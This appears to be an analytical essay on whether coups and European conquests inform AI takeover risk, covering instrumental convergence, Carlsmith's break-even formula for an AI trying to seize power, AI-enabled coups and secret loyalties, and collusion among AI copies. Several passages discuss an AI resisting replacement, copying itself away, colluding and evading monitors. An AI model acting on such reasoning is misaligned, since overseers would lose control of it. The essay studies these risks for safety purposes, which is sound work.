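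Researchers could also ask a model what happened to rulers who lost power by force, and compare its answers with Goemans's data. A model that relied on the most famous cases would probably overestimate how many of these rulers died. It could then be too pessimistic about losing power, as well as too optimistic about seizing it.

Those questions would reveal a mistake but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers could use Tice and colleagues' method and vary what a model reads about failures. They could invent a set of countries with 1,000 coup attempts, 300 of them successful, and write several versions of the history.

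| Version | Articles about successes | Articles about failures | Share about successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 400 failures missing | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Nothing missing, but four articles on each success | 1,200 | 700 | 63% |
| 400 failures missing, plus a report giving the true rate | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Copies of the same model would each read one version and estimate the chance that a new coup in these countries would succeed. If the copy that read four articles on each success gave 63%, its estimate would reflect the number of articles instead of the number of coups. If the copy that read the report gave 30% and the copy that didn't gave 50%, one good statistic would be enough to correct for the omission of hundreds of failed coups.

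To test for imitation, the same copies should also finish a story about a colonel whom plotters have approached. To test for expectations about AI, they should answer Tice and colleagues' questions about what an AI should do. None of the articles should mention AI, and in each version half should be admiring of the plotters and half condemning, so that a difference in tone couldn't explain the results.

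The experiment need not be expensive, because researchers could start with an existing model. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding them only at the end of training, after a model had trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). With a final billion tokens, half of them from those documents, misaligned choices fell to 15.2% after further training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included from the start. Researchers could also train several copies of the existing model on each version to see how much the results vary by chance.

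If missing failures changed only the estimates, better statistics on coups would mainly improve the advice that models give. If the colonel in the story also became bolder, the missing failures would be affecting how models write human characters. A change in the answers about AI would be the most worrying result, because it would mean that a model had applied what it had learned about colonels to itself.

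## Whether the human record applies to an AI

An AI could seek power without having learned anything from Rawlings or Rockefeller, because power would help with whatever it is trying to do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, and to gather money and information. These aims are called convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would share them.

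In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about when a machine would prefer to keep its options open. Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and bring about one of nine other outcomes. If we know nothing about its values and so treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it prefers to stay on. The theorems extend this idea to long sequences of choices. However the machine values the outcomes, at least as many ways of reassigning those values among the outcomes favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer.

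### From useful to dangerous

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a much stronger claim, that many AIs would seek so much power that people would permanently lose control.

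Thorstad doesn't think Turner's theorems establish the stronger claim. At most, they suggest that an AI would resist being switched off, not that it would take over. They also depend on how we count options. Suppose the machine above could retire to a closed world and count sheep there in 91 different ways, instead of shutting down. Then 91 of its 100 possible outcomes are harmless, and by the same reasoning it will probably retire. One could reply that the 91 outcomes are nearly identical and shouldn't count separately, but that would concede that counting outcomes isn't a good way to predict what the machine would do.

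We also learn little about how a particular agent will behave by shuffling its values. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, more shuffled versions of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

That is a good objection to the theorems, but it is reassuring only if training gives AIs decent values. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o refused when asked about giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave the right moral reasons, though a good answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

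Tarsney offers the best reply for the original argument, though a modest one. He proves that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal, but also that no definition can rank every pair of situations by how much power they give. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

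| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it by ruling out an outcome | Chance of getting it by boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| One particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

We can't say which option the agent would choose without knowing its goals. The exception is an agent that can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because no other position could suit it better. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is most informative about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about AIs in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for that much and trying is risky.

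Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's point about training stands. But their positions are closer than they first appear. An AI with a real chance of near-absolute power would need values that rule out taking it. For other AIs, a lot depends on the odds of success and the alternatives to seeking power.

How much power an AI would need to disempower people depends on what they would lose. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, distinguishes AIs that control people illegitimately from AIs that leave them unable to build good lives, or that take away humanity's influence over the future of civilisation. Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, and doubts that AIs will seek power insatiably.

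### When an AI would have reason to try

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, argues that an AI would have reason to seek power against its developers' wishes only if it can make plans and stick to them, considers taking power as an option, and cares about results in the world far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, might benefit from stealing computing power but wouldn't have time to do it.

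Even then, taking power has to look better to the AI than the alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how bad getting caught would be, how much she likes her job and how much she objects to lying and stealing.

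The break-even rule already covers all of these except the last. Let c be the cost, to the agent, of doing things it objects to, and suppose it pays that cost whether it wins or loses. Trying is worthwhile if pW + (1 − p)F − c > A, so the break-even chance becomes

p* = (A + c − F) / (W − F).

With winning worth 10 and failing −10, some invented AIs would compare as follows.

| The AI's situation | A | c | Break-even chance |
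|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to its work, with no scruples | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Content with its work, with no scruples | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| Content, and dislikes deceiving people | 5 | 4 | 95% |
| Content, and strongly dislikes it | 5 | 8 | Never worth trying |
| Expects a replacement with different goals | −8 | 0 | 10% |

The AI in the last row is in much the same position as an officer who expects to die in the next purge. Its developers could make an attempt to seize power less attractive by changing what the AI values, making success less likely or giving it a better alternative. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime in a similar way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

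These safeguards matter less if an AI can take over easily by many routes. It hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a route it doesn't consider wrong, so it has reason to try even if it only slightly prefers ruling to the alternative. Carlsmith thinks an AI could plausibly reach that position if progress is very fast, but this isn't certain, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help to restrain it. The human record provides little evidence about such an easy takeover, because even elite officers fail in about a quarter of their coup attempts.

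### Doing without accomplices

Human plotters need other people's help, as Jair Bolsonaro found when two of his military commanders refused to join him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could let a human coup leader do without it.

A head of state could replace soldiers with robots that obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure to deploy quickly buys robots that follow both the law and the president, but nobody has made clear which comes first, so some of the robots carry out illegal orders. The head of an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty to himself. That model would pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build, until some of them were running military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into robots the army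 already has.

Replacing human supporters with robots could save a ruler a lot of money. In the selectorate example, even easily replaced supporters cost the leader about half of her budget. Robots would need power and repairs, but not bribes. A ruler could also dismiss the people who had helped him win, and Forethought suggests that coup leaders might then stay in power indefinitely.

All this would require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, and robots that can do the work of soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought described such systems as far beyond those of the time. Such AI also wouldn't end the dictator's dilemma, because a ruler who relies on it can't easily tell whether it is obeying him or only pretending to. Forethought accepts that someone might stage a successful coup with AIs that have hidden goals and then lose power to them,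 much as General Acheampong of Ghana lost it to his chief of staff.

An AI that wanted power for itself could use copies of itself as accomplices. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a model as efficient as the human brain. But software can't drive to a power station and repair it. Until robots can do such work, an AI would have to persuade, pay or trick people to get it done.

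### Distrust among allies

Copies of an AI might be able to trust one another more than human plotters can. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each of whom has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The plot stays secret about 60% of the time. If the plotters are instead ten copies of an AI that always make the same decision, with the same 5% chance of reporting, it stays secret 95% of the time.

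The same similarity makes the copies easier to investigate. If an overseer catches one of them plotting, the rest are suspect too. Researchers can also test a model with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which no president could do with a general.

Copies of an AI may not share aims, either. Carlsmith points out that each might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would. If so, they would face the same problem as the ruling group in the model Gehlbach and colleagues describe, whose members can't promise to spare one another later. AIs from different companies would usually have to make a deal to work together, and one company might have trained its model well even if another had not.

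### Ageing and punishment

An AI doesn't grow old, so its supporters would have no reason to worry about its health. But a ruler who never aged could still be overthrown. He would last about 29 years on average if his yearly risk of irregular removal stayed at 3.5%, roughly what Goemans estimates for autocrats after their first year. Not aging would help him most if he had also dealt with the colleagues who might overthrow him.

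Developers also replace today's models with better ones after a short time. An AI that cared about keeping its present goals might therefore have more reason to act soon than a middle-aged general does. An AI that only wanted to do its current task well would not have this reason to hurry.

Prison and death deter people partly because people want to live, avoid pain and protect their families. An AI might care about none of these for their own sake. If its copies share a goal, switching one off does little damage to that goal as long as the others keep running. But a failed attempt to seize power could lead the developer to withdraw every copy and watch its successors more closely, just as a failed coup often strengthens the ruler. A far-sighted AI would count that as a serious loss even if it didn't fear punishment.

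### Rivals, monitoring and inexperience

An AI's rivals could include governments, companies and other AIs. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI and its rivals need not fight, because standard models of conflict rarely predict war as the normal outcome. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100, the stronger side would win a war 80% of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect a net 70 from a war and the weaker side 10. Both would do better with any agreement that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 and the weaker side the rest.

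The commenter thinks such models should apply to AIs because they allow for large differences in power and goals. That seems right, but it assumes that the agreement will last. If the stronger side is an AI that keeps improving, its chance of winning might rise to 95% within a year. A war would then be worth 85 to it, so it would no longer accept a share of 80. Svolik's dictators outgrow their allies in a similar way. If the weaker side expects this, it may decide to fight while its odds are better.

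Other AIs could also help people keep control, for example by checking code for hidden flaws or reviewing suspicious actions. Carlsmith warns that this protection fails if the AIs collude, or if several stop obeying people at around the same time. AIs with no long-term goals may be able to do some of the checking, and they would have less reason to collude.

An AI also has weaknesses that human plotters don't. A large model needs many specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity, so it can't flee as easily as a deposed ruler can. To copy itself elsewhere, it would have to find other suitable computers and keep their owners from noticing. Developers can also read what a model writes and examine some of what happens inside it, whereas rulers have never been able to inspect a general's thoughts. These methods aren't yet reliable enough to catch everything.

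Models have also had little practice at real politics. An AI can attempt millions of programming problems and find out at once whether each answer works. It can practice coups only in simulation, and a simulated army may not behave like a real one. Superior reasoning might make up for this, but we can't learn from historical cases how much.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three European conquerors to argue that an AI might need much less than overwhelming force or miraculous technology to take over.

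| Conqueror | Starting force | What he won |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca emperor as a hostage, then the capital, Cuzco |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 |

Kokotajlo says that European conquerors such as Cortés had better technology than their opponents, but not vastly better. They knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled among themselves. Cortés had to leave Tenochtitlan to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks they won partly through cunning and experience. The Portuguese, for instance, had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. An AI with a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy might start as an adviser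 to one human faction and end up in charge.

Kokotajlo's cases are weak evidence about how often such attempts succeed because of how he chose them. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and looked for a third. He denies cherry-picking, arguing that three such victories by people from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence. He deserves credit for making a prediction before he looked. But someone who searches for another great conqueror will find one who succeeded, because failed expeditions are much less famous.

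When asked about failures after a later talk, Kokotajlo guessed in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. If those are counted as the failures, three successes would be a success rate of 20% to 33%. That figure means little, though, because Afonso, one of the three successes, wasn't in the Americas, and a party that starves in a forest never tests its strength against an empire.

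Other ventures met serious opposition. *Extending Conquest History* (Vergara and Quiroz, 2024) describes how Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the Aztec war, took about 700 men to the Andes in 1534 to claim part of the Inca lands. Nearly all of them defected to Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro, and Alvarado settled for a payment. The Welsers, a German banking house, failed to establish a lasting colony in Venezuela, and in 1640 the Mapuche of Chile still controlled their own territory. The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists* reviews a book by the Oxford scholar Simon Park that retells early European exploration as a story of disasters.

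Historians also question whether a few hundred Spaniards really defeated an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 1% of his army was Spanish. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books and calls the usual question of how so few Spaniards won "misleading". Groups such as the Tlaxcalans fought the Aztecs for their own political reasons and found the Spaniards useful. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, sees the city's fall as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

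This undermines the popular story more than it undermines Kokotajlo's argument, because he himself describes conquest as largely diplomacy, in which each victory attracts allies for the next fight. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their local allies and claimed authority over the whole region. A human faction that used an AI to defeat its enemies could make the same mistake as the Tlaxcalans. But Spanish control took far longer to establish than the dates in the table suggest. Another historian, Matthew Restall, argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century.

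Disease is a more serious problem for the comparison. Smallpox struck during Cortés's war, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers objected, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. His main counterexample is Afonso, who won without the help of plague or civil war.

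But Afonso took ports rather than an empire. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. Disease helped them in the Americas, while in Asia and Africa they deferred to strong states and controlled the sea mainly because land powers cared little about it. A StrategyPage review of the book notes that outside the Americas, Europeans held mostly small coastal footholds. So none of the three cases shows a small force taking over an empire that wasn't weakened by disease or division.

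Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he expected to conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic. A 10% chance of an AI takeover would alarm everyone else, but it would be a poor bet for the AI unless the gain from winning were at least nine times the loss from failing, or the alternative to trying were very bad. Even the winners didn't always enjoy what they had won. Pizarro and Almagro went to war with each other, and both died violently within a decade of taking Cuzco.

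Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. A conqueror who captured an emperor could control everyone who obeyed him, but had to defeat a people without an emperor village by village. This pattern in the conquests may be more useful than the odds. It supports Forethought's advice that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

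### Which patterns would carry over

Some patterns in the human record come from the situation people are in, so they should hold for any agent in the same situation. Others depend on human bodies or psychology.

| Pattern in the human record | What it seems to rest on | Would it hold for AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders back the side they expect to win | Strategy | Yes, if they can choose sides |
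| Allies unite against a member who becomes too strong | Strategy | Yes, unless they share goals or can guarantee their future behaviour |
| Equal rivals use up much of the prize in fighting for it | Strategy | Yes, if several AIs compete |
| People spend more on contests than theory predicts | Probably psychology | Unclear |
| Ageing rulers lose their supporters | Biology | No, but newer models may replace older ones |
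| The threat of prison or death deters plotters | Mostly biology | Only if being caught would harm the AI's goals |

Language models learn from human writing, so they may acquire behavior that in people comes from biology rather than strategy. A model has no body to protect, but it might still write and act like someone afraid of dying. It could also pick up the overconfidence that leads people into contests they should avoid.

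Even if a pattern in the human record applies to AIs, the numbers may differ. Insiders should have better chances than outsiders in almost any organisation, but the 76% and 29% success rates for elite and combat officers come from human armies, and nobody has a comparable list of attempts by AIs. The closest thing to an elite officer would be an AI that already runs a government's computer systems or helps to train its own successor, and people decide whether to give it that job.
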